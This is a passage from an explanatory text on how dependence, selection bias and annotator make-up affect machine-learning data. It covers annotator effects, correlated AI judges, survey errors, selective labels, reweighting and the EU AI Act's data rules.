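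Homan and colleagues used a model of this kind, a Bayesian multilevel model, and found that combinations of race and gender mattered. Some versions of analysis of variance, an older technique, can handle overlapping dependencies in balanced crossed data. Homan and colleagues' claim that the technique cannot handle such dependencies is therefore too strong, but their data were far from balanced.

### How a random split hides the dependence

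A random split of the company's 10,000 comments into 80% for training and 20% for testing would put about 80 of each author's comments in the training set and 20 in the test set. If the model learns the authors' habits in training, this raises its test score. The score is a fair estimate of how well the model would do on further comments by the same 100 people, but it is probably too high for comments by new authors.

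Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured this on three datasets whose annotators had written the questions or sentences. They trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, with and without each annotator's identity as an extra input. They also tested it on items written by annotators who were absent from the training data, using five sets of five annotators for each dataset, and compared the results with random splits of the same size.

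| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity | Change on unseen annotators (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −12.4 to −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

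The gain from annotator identity on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA comes from a set of only about 44 questions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but accuracy fell on all five OpenBookQA sets.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen annotators' questions just because those questions were harder. They held out each dataset's five most productive annotators one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's items into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the items were just hard, this should barely help. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of the person's items rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had not learned the person's habits before. On MNLI it hardly changed, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from difficulty. They attribute this contrast to MNLI being much larger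 and spreading the work more evenly, whereas a few people wrote most of the other two datasets.

As a remedy, they proposed using different annotators for the training and test sets. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, replicated the drop on new reading-comprehension questions and found it was worse for models trained on questions by annotators who took shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, had a model answer multiple-choice questions about television clips without seeing the clips. Its accuracy was 50.6% when the same ten annotators wrote the training and test questions. When they tested it on questions by an annotator left out of training, accuracy fell by 2 to 21 points for nine of the annotators and rose by 23 points for the tenth. They did not control for difficulty, and the answers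 to the tenth annotator's questions seem to have been easy for anyone to guess.

Whether to split by person depends on the target population. Anglin advises it when a model will be used on texts by new people, but sees no need for it if the model will only classify texts by people already in the data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, kept the same annotators in training and test sets because they wanted to predict how each known annotator would label further items. One of their datasets has 82 annotators with an average of 2,361 labels each. Even with a ρ of only 0.05, those 194,000 labels would provide no more information about annotators in general than about 1,600 independent labels.

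### People who are linked to one another

Friends tend to resemble each other in age, race, education and opinions, a pattern that sociologists call homophily. People may choose friends like themselves, influence the friends they have, or live in the same surroundings as their friends, and network data from a single point in time rarely show which of these explains the resemblance.

Random draws of users from a network would also be i.i.d. Observations become dependent when researchers collect people by following links, such as from one account to its followers, or when they analyse a whole network at once. If everyone has d friends in the data, and friends' scores have a correlation of ρ, the earlier derivation gives a design effect of 1 + dρ. For 50 friends and ρ = 0.05, that is 3.5, and it is higher if friends of friends also resemble each other. Network data is also harder to split into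 training and test sets than comments grouped by author, because chains of friendship connect most users of a large site, so any split cuts some links.

Many fairness methods assume that a person's record contains everything the model uses about that person. One such method withholds the person's group from the model, but in a network the model may be able to infer it from the person's friends. If two groups are equally large and each friend has an 80% chance of being from the same group as the person, guessing that the person belongs to the majority group among ten friends is right about 98% of the time.

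Another method drops records from the larger group until the groups are the same size. This doesn't change the remaining records if they are independent, but in a network it also removes the dropped people from their friends' lists of connections, which changes the friends' inputs. Tests that change a person's recorded group and check whether the decision changes have a similar problem. Someone from another group would probably have had different friends too, so changing only the group produces a record of a person who is unlikely to exist.

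### Annotators who share an AI model

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of human annotators, often several at once in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language-reasoning items, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

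Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, with ten annotators equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the estimate uses labels drawn at random from each item's pool of human answers, which removes any dependence caused by one person's habits or annotators' shared background. Real human panels may therefore be less independent than Kohli estimates.

Adding more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kinds of items and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The spread of the models' answers matched the spread of human answers as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item would. A measure of how varied the models' deviations were gave higher values, from 4.2 to 6.5. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but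 less redundant ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

A panel of judges can be useful even when its votes are worth only a few independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge. But in Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the panel. Asking one model repeatedly adds very little. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on one test.

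Shared mistakes can also change a study's conclusions. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) used four models, each with five prompts, to judge whether replies to YouTube videos were rational. Most of the 20 combinations agreed with the human coders about 85% of the time, but simulations showed that their answers seemed to vary randomly around a common AI answer rather than around the human one. The human labels showed no significant link between rationality and whether the video was satire. All 20 combinations showed a positive link, which in most cases differed significantly from the human result. Averaging them would therefore have made the wrong answer look more certain.

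Human annotators can become dependent in the same way if they all see the same AI suggestions. If each of five annotators adopts the suggestion 60% of the time and otherwise decides alone, with the same chance of error in both cases, the correlation between two annotators' errors is 0.6² = 0.36. The five annotators then provide about as much information as two independent ones.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Without help, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw those labels as suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. All five annotators chose 8% of the GPT-4 labels without help and 38% when the suggestions were highlighted on the screen. Annotators assigned the theme "basing decisions on data"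 to 4 excerpts without help and to 19 when they saw the suggestions as plain text.

Some of this convergence could be improvement, if the suggestions drew attention to themes that people had overlooked. The experiment can't rule that out, because the task has no independent right answer. But it does show that labels made with a model's suggestions are unsafe for testing that model. GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same.

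Other studies found smaller effects. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, had 18 volunteers divide videos into events. AI suggestions raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and assisted annotators matched the consensus as closely as unassisted ones did. The researchers take this as evidence that the suggestions did not distort anyone's judgement, but the test was weak because assisted annotators supplied half of the labels behind the consensus.

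In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful content that combines text and images, annotators agreed nearly as much without AI hints (0.57) as with them (0.59). But the annotators who worked without hints had already used them and may have learned from them. The hints could also have changed which labels annotators chose, even though agreement was similar.

How much an AI suggestion influences annotators may depend on the annotator as well as the task. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports only a weak tendency to leave AI errors uncorrected when people checked tables of emissions data, a task with right answers. Annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, but this link is tentative because more than half of the annotators skipped the survey on attitudes. If it holds, judgements would be least independent among people who trust AI, and a group in which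 such trust is common would supply fewer independent judgements than its size suggests.

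## Who gets into the data: selection and representative samples

Observations can be independent and still come from the wrong population. Suppose a hospital uses its own patients' records to predict who in the city will develop diabetes. The records leave out people who never see a doctor, so they follow the distribution of patients, not of city residents.

### How people go missing

Coverage error occurs when part of the target population has no chance of entering the data. Web text, the main source of training data for language models, contains nothing written by people who never publish online, however many pages a developer collects.

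Non-response occurs when people who are asked for data do not supply it. A company might ask 10,000 users of its app to rate a chatbot's reply and get 300 ratings. Even if the company chose the 10,000 at random, the users decided whether to answer, and those annoyed by the reply may have been more eager to do so.

With self-selection, people enter the data through their own decisions instead of being sampled. Hospital records are partly self-selected. If two people have the same chest pain, one may go to hospital and leave a record while the other stays at home because of the cost.

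The amount of harm depends on what the selection is related to. If few older people use an app, but those who do are typical of their age, the data will have the wrong proportion of older people but the right distribution within each group. If the older users are also unusually good with technology, the distribution for older people will be wrong too.

### What a small correlation costs

Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the damage. Let R be 1 for each person in the population whom the data include and 0 for everyone else, let f be the share of the population included, and let Y be the outcome of interest, with standard deviation σ. The average outcome among the people in the data is E[RY]/f, where E is the average over the whole population. Its error is therefore

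E[RY]/f − E[Y] = Cov(R, Y)/f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing ρ for the correlation between R and Y, this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is pure algebra, so it holds for any way of collecting data, as long as the recorded answers are true. (This ρ is not the intraclass correlation.)

Meng applied the formula to polls before the 2016 US presidential election, when about 230 million people were eligible to vote. Suppose the polls together reached 1% of them, or 2.3 million, that voters were evenly split, and that the correlation between answering and supporting a given candidate had a magnitude of 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, also 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are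 about as accurate as 400 random draws. Someone who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.07 points, but the actual error would be about 38 times as large.

When only 1% of an evenly split population answers, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.005 is less negligible than it sounds. In this example, it means that 0.95% of the candidate's supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Meng estimated a negative correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's supporters from a large online survey, so the raw answers understated Trump's support.

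Random sampling works so well because it keeps the correlation tiny. Its typical size in a random sample from a population of N people is 1/√(N − 1), which is about 0.00007 for 230 million. The correlation in the example is 76 times that. The same selection would be hard to notice in a small population. In a town of 23,000 voters, a 1% poll would have 230 respondents, and the 2.5-point error would fall within the ordinary 6.6-point margin of error. Meng uses the term Big Data Paradox for the way people become surer of a wrong answer as they get more data.

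Calculating ρ requires information from outside the data, such as an election result, because R is 1 for everyone in the data. Sometimes a rough comparison of ρ between two sources is enough to choose between them. Meng asks whether to trust a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate or a set of administrative records covering 80% of the population. By the formula, the records give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover 50% of the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times.

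### Three surveys of the same vaccine

Election results are one of the few chances to check a survey against the truth. Covid vaccination in the United States was another, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first dose.

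| Survey | Responses | Where respondents came from | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Households with a known email address or mobile number, about 81% of the Census Bureau's list | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 4.2 points |

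In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Its error in mid-May was 17 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of about 9 people if the standard deviation is about 0.5 ((0.5/0.17)² ≈ 9). The 95% confidence intervals of the Axios-Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Facebook survey were too narrow to see on a graph.

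Education explains part of the error. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its organisers adjusted for age and gender. These people were less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Household Pulse adjusted for education and race, and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that both large surveys also had too few rural people, and perhaps the wrong balance of political views.

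Recruitment seems to have mattered more than adjustment. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey for age and gender only, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccine uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. Dropping the 21 Axios-Ipsos panellists who had no internet access of their own raised the estimate by half a point, although they were only about 2% of that wave's 995 respondents.

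Bias in a survey can also distort estimates of change over time and comparisons between places. The two large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March their rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the official ranking, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26. By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74.

The error could have grown even if nobody's willingness to answer surveys had changed. Early in 2021, who was vaccinated depended largely on eligibility rules. Later, people could choose, and if those who chose the vaccine were also more likely to answer surveys, the correlation between vaccination and responding would have risen. How well the same respondents represent the population can therefore depend on the question.

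The official counts themselves had errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the calculations assuming the counts were off by 5% and 10%. A small sample does not guarantee quality either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the official figure.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Sometimes everyone is in the data but only some people have a label. A bank knows whether people repaid the loans it granted, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. These are called selective labels because an earlier decision determined who got one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, tax and financial auditing, and content moderation.

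Bail is the most studied case. A US judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, and a model might help by predicting who will fail to return to court. Defendants who stay in jail do appear in court, because the authorities bring them there. As *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains, their appearance therefore doesn't show what they would have done if released. A developer who labeled them "appeared" would train the model to predict that the defendants judges considered most risky will always return to court.

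Leaving the detained defendants out causes a different error. Suppose half of young defendants have a relative in the courtroom. Judges notice this, but it is not in the file. If released, 10% of those with a relative there would miss their trial, compared with 50% of those without. Suppose also that judges release only those with a relative there. The labelled data then show that 10% of young defendants miss their trial, and a model trained on these data would recommend releasing all young defendants, even though 30% of them would miss their trial.

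*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a model that is supposed to estimate how likely any defendant is to miss the trial, but learns how likely this is among defendants whom a judge already thought safe to release. The released defendants may well be i.i.d. draws from their own distribution. This violates the i.i.d. assumption only when someone uses the model on all defendants.

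A held-out test set with the same gap doesn't reveal the problem. In the example, a test on released defendants would confirm the 10%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the general point that benchmarks measure a model's error only on people whose outcomes earlier decisions made observable.

Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes of applicants they refused, a practice known in the industry as "reject inference" (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). The estimates rest on an assumption the lender cannot check, usually that refused and accepted applicants with the same file would have behaved alike. A similar assumption about defendants doesn't help when the law makes some of them ineligible for bail, because no released defendants are comparable with them. A lender can get real evidence by approving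 a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but courts could hardly do the same with defendants.

### Records that follow earlier predictions

In a feedback loop, a model's predictions influence which data people collect next, and that data is used to train the next version of the model. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences a month. Police record half of the offences in the district they patrol and a tenth of those in the other, and each month they patrol the district that had more recorded offences the month before. If A happens to have 11 recorded offences in the first month and B has 10, police patrol A and from then on record about 50 offences a month there and 10 in B. Further months of records would strengthen the false impression that A has five times as much crime.

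Feedback loops break both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. New records depend on earlier ones, and their distribution no longer matches that of the offences.

In 2016, the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac ran a published predictive policing algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. They found that it would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was similar in both groups. When they assumed that officers would find additional offences wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions became more concentrated on the same places. These additional offences were simulated, so the study is evidence of what the algorithm would do, not of what happened in Oakland.

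Selective labels can also create a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which every model in a range accepts the same single type of person, and everyone accepted has the same outcome. Retraining only on the accepted people pushes the model to the most extreme setting in the range. No label can push it back, because the people who might have had a different outcome are never labeled.

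### What "representative" can mean

People call a dataset representative for several reasons, and a dataset can deserve the word in one sense but not in another.

| Meaning | What to check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection: everyone in the population had a known chance of inclusion | How the collectors chose people, and how many of those people answered | A small sample can differ from the population by chance |
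| Matching shares: the data have the same percentages as the population for chosen characteristics, such as age and gender | The data's make-up against a census | Any characteristic that nobody matched |
| Coverage of groups: the data include enough people from each group to measure it | The number of records per group | The overall average, if small groups have more than their share |
| Fit to use: the data resemble the cases the model will meet | The conditions of collection against those of use | The model's accuracy for some groups |

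Most disputes involve random selection and matching a sample's group shares to the population's. Random selection protects against bias in every variable, including those nobody thought of, whereas matching protects only the matched variables and those closely related to them. Bradley and colleagues argue that a large error on one variable, such as vaccination, is enough to prove that a survey as a whole isn't statistically representative. Organisers who want to rely on its other answers need a specific reason to think those answers are unrelated to whatever went wrong. However, a match on one variable doesn't prove that the rest of the survey is sound.

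### Proportional or equal numbers

A sample that matches each group's share of the population can contain too few records from a small group to measure a model's error rate on that group precisely. Suppose a company can afford to test a model on 1,000 records, and a minority makes up 5% of the population. A proportional sample contains 50 records from the minority. If the model gets 30% of them wrong, the standard error of that figure is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 percentage points. A sample split equally between the minority and the majority contains 500 minority records, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

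Equal numbers make the overall error rate less precise, because the majority still counts for 95% of it but now supplies 500 records instead of 950. If the error rate is 30% in both groups, the standard error of the overall figure rises from 1.4 to 1.9 points. A compromise is often better value:

| Records from minority / majority | Standard error, minority | Standard error, majority | Standard error, overall |
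|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 950 | 6.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 / 800 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 500 / 500 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |

Taking 200 records from the minority halves the uncertainty about its error rate and adds almost none elsewhere. Equal numbers make more sense when the main purpose is to compare the two groups, because the standard error of the difference between them falls from 6.6 points with a proportional sample to 2.9. These figures apply to measuring a model's errors, not to whether more training data from a group would reduce them.

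Oversampling also requires knowing who belongs to the group. If no list exists, the company has to contact about 10,000 random people to find 500 from a 5% minority. It could instead recruit them through a community organisation, but the organisation's members may differ from the rest of the minority.

### Reweighting and its premise

When groups' shares of the data differ from their shares of the population, analysts can give each record a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. Suppose 30% of a city's residents are over 65, but they supply only 5% of the recordings for testing a speech recogniser. The recogniser gets 20% of the older speakers' recordings wrong and 10% of everyone else's. The raw error rate is 10.5%. With a weight of 6 for older speakers (30%/5%) and 0.74 for the others (70%/95%), the error rate is 13%.

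The 13% is right only if the recogniser fails equally often on recorded and unrecorded members of each group. Suppose only one in ten older residents uses the app that collects the recordings, and the recogniser would fail on 40% of recordings from the other nine. The true rate for older residents is then 38%, and the rate for the city is 18.4%. Weighting corrected less than a third of the error, and no one could detect the rest from the recordings.

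Weighting by more characteristics makes it more plausible that people in the data resemble the people they represent. Older app users, for example, may resemble other older people with the same education and income more than they resemble older people in general. But the groups also become smaller, and some may have no records at all, which no weight can make up for.

Weights also reduce precision. In the speech example, 1,000 recordings would have an effective sample size of about 430 after weighting. In one wave of the Household Pulse, people with no more than a high-school education were 14% of respondents and 39% of the population, so each counted almost three times on average. Even before allowing for bias, the survey's weights cut its effective sample size by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8, from 75,000 to roughly 16,000.

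A more general method weights each person by one divided by their chance of being in the data. If someone had a 1 in 1,000 chance, their record represents 1,000 people. This removes the bias when the chances are known, as they are in a well-run random survey. With volunteered data, analysts have to estimate the chances, and an estimate of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 doubles a record's weight. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces error, but thinks it can't realistically make a huge volunteered dataset as good as a random sample of the same size.

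Analysts can also weight a survey so that it reproduces a known total. Since June 2021, one US panel has adjusted its Covid surveys to match the official vaccination count. Its vaccination estimate therefore matches that count by construction, so analysts can no longer use it to check the panel's other answers.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires representative data for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also be as complete and free of errors as possible, and have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups the provider intends the system to be used on. If the purpose requires it, the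 data must reflect the particular place, context and behaviour involved.

Article 10 sets no numerical threshold and does not require random sampling. Its wording comes closest to requiring that data fit their intended use and cover the relevant groups, and a provider can combine several datasets to meet the standard. The provider must also document where the data came from, state its assumptions about what they measure, identify gaps, and look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article singles out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For high-risk systems that involve no training, these rules apply only to the test data.

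Checking for bias often requires information that European data protection law restricts, such as ethnic origin or health. The original Article 10 had a paragraph allowing its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and put a broader rule in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access and reuse, record why they needed the data, and not pass it to anyone else.

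The new article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. It already applies, so that companies can prepare, but the European Union has postponed the requirements of Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

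Article 4a also requires organisations to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the people concerned, but if the system's users change after the deletion, the organisation may have to collect such data again to check whether the correction still works.

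## How labels differ with who gives them

The people who label a dataset are a sample too. A company can pick its comments perfectly at random and still get the labels from an unusual set of people. For any item, the chance of a given label depends on the make-up of the annotator pool, the set of people from whom the labels come:

P(label | item) = Σ w_g · P(label | item, g)

Suppose 30% of group A and 70% of group B would call a comment insulting. If 90% of the annotators in a pool come from A, they will call it insulting 34% of the time. If 90% come from B, they will do so 66% of the time. The labels can be i.i.d. in either case if annotators are drawn at random from their pool and give one label each. The i.i.d. assumption fails if a model is trained on one pool's labels and then used for people who judge like the other pool, which is a concept shift.

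### Who the annotators are

Developers and researchers find annotators through online survey panels, contractors, or crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people pick up small paid tasks. None of these methods samples at random from the people a model will serve. In *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) describes a growing global workforce of marginalised people in precarious labour markets.

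Surveys of this workforce differ a great deal. Of the data workers Raymond (2026) surveyed in Egypt, 76% were men and 74% were aged 18 to 34. They earned an average of about $59 a month from the platforms, or 40% of the country's minimum wage. In the United States, Oxford Economics (2025) found that 84% of annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the wider workforce. But *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reported a median wage of $15 an hour and found that 25% relied on public assistance. The two American surveys may have reached different parts of the industry. Their backers also have opposite interests, since Scale AI, which sells annotation, promotes the first, and a trade union co-produced the second.

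People who use a finished dataset often can't tell who labelled it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about their annotators' sociodemographics.

### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of annotators report several measures of effect size, and the same number means different things on different measures.

Pearson's r is the usual measure of correlation and runs from −1 to 1. If r between an attitude and a rating is −0.5, annotators one standard deviation above average on the attitude tend to give ratings half a standard deviation below average.

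Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If d is 0.3 and ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group 58% of the time, compared with 50% when d is 0.

Cramér's V is for categories, such as political ideology and a yes/no label:

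V = √(χ² / (N · (k − 1)))

The chi-squared statistic χ² measures how far the counts in a table are from what they would be if the two variables were unrelated. N is the number of labels, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 to 1. If one group applies a label 60% of the time and another group of the same size applies it 40% of the time, V is 0.2.

The formula r = d/√(d² + 1/(pq)) converts a d to an r, where p and q are the two groups' shares of the annotators. A d of 0.30 is an r of 0.15 if the groups are equally large, and less if they aren't.

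### Attitudes, race and offensive posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Afterwards the annotators answered questions about their politics, identity and attitudes, including a scale for racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

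For the anti-Black posts, the strongest links were with attitudes:

| Characteristic of the annotator | Link with offensiveness ratings | Link with racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 |
| Altruism | r = 0.38 | r = 0.44 |
| Conservatism | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
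| Empathy | r = 0.29 | r = 0.29 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Black compared with White | d = 0.30 | Not significant |

Black annotators gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White annotators 3.59. The standardized difference (d) is 0.30. Because 13% of the annotators were Black and 85% were White, this is equivalent to a correlation (r) of about 0.10, a fifth the size of the correlation for racist beliefs.

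The correlations with attitudes are probably higher than they would be for a single label, because they use each annotator's average over five posts, which evens out some of the randomness in individual ratings. The attitude scale and the posts also overlap somewhat. One post asks why there is no white history month, and someone who resents minorities may agree with it. Annotators rated the posts before answering the attitude questions, so the ratings could also have influenced those answers.

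The link with conservatism was reversed for posts with swearing, which conservative annotators found more offensive (r = 0.17), as did those who valued tradition (r = 0.25). For posts in African American English, offensiveness ratings had no significant links with annotators' characteristics. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09), and the link between conservatism and racism ratings (r = 0.08) just missed significance. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, contrary to what Sap and colleagues had expected.

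Their second study was closer to how developers build datasets. It had 571 posts and 173 annotators, with six labels per post, two each from White conservatives, White liberals and Black annotators. This time, conservatives did rate posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. The gap was largest for posts with a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the targeted group use among themselves. For anti-Black posts, annotators with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings, but the links with conservatism and race were no longer significant. This may be partly because the study measured each attitude with one question instead of a full scale. The statistical model adjusted for differences between annotators but not between posts, so the results probably carry over to new posts less well than they appear to.

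Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had people decide whether each of 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election contained conspiracy theories, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The strongest link between an annotator characteristic and a label was between political ideology and "speculation" (V = 0.27), which centrists used most. The reported link with ideology was weaker for hate speech (V = 0.17) and conspiracy theories (V = 0.06). Annotators further to the right were more likely to label a post as hate speech. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sap and colleagues, because the definition of hate speech in this study included false statements that damage someone's reputation, and the posts were about elections, so politicians were likely targets.

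Although there are about 3,000 labels, the evidence is limited because they came from only 34 people, of whom three were Republicans and one was very conservative. Each person gave about 88 labels, so individual habits can look like effects of ideology. If 10% of the variance in a label came from some people using it more readily than others, V would typically be about 0.11 even if ideology made no difference. The V of 0.27 is well above that, but a few individuals could easily account for the weaker links.

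### Similar averages, different comments

Groups can also give similar ratings on average and still disagree about particular items. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of Americans label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. Each pool gave every comment five labels on a four-point scale of toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion.

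The overall differences were tiny. The odds that a control annotator gave a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those for an LGBTQ annotator, so if 10% of the LGBTQ pool called a comment toxic, about 9.6% of the control pool would. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. They differed more on threats, where the control pool's odds of seeing one were 0.71 times those of the African American pool, but the control pool was slightly more likely to see insults. Goyal and colleagues' regression did not adjust for individual annotators, so even its significant differences are less certain than they appear.

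Individual comments showed much larger gaps. The African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on about the same share. The gaps went in both directions, so they mostly canceled out in the averages. One comment predicted that people would call a white man who shot two police officers mentally ill instead of a terrorist. All five control annotators found it toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. Another comment pointedly noted that a killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American annotators found it toxic, and no control annotator did.

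These two comments are among the 100 with the largest gaps. Some of the other gaps must be due to chance, because two groups of five people from the same pool would also disagree sometimes. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two such groups would differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the pools. Better evidence is that 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. But people within each pool may also disagree more about comments that mention an identity.

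Screening the annotators could have hidden real differences in how people label. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 practice questions correctly and saw an explanation after each wrong answer. The contractor then chose the most accurate candidates. This process selects and trains people to judge alike. The annotators were also all aged 18 to 35.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a post was about with ratings from outsiders. It separated cases where outsiders missed harm that members saw from cases where outsiders saw harm that members didn't. Total disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Outsiders gave posts targeting Asian people lower toxicity ratings than members. The paper suggests that greater sensitivity in the United States may lead outsiders to overestimate harm to some other groups.

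### Combinations of characteristics

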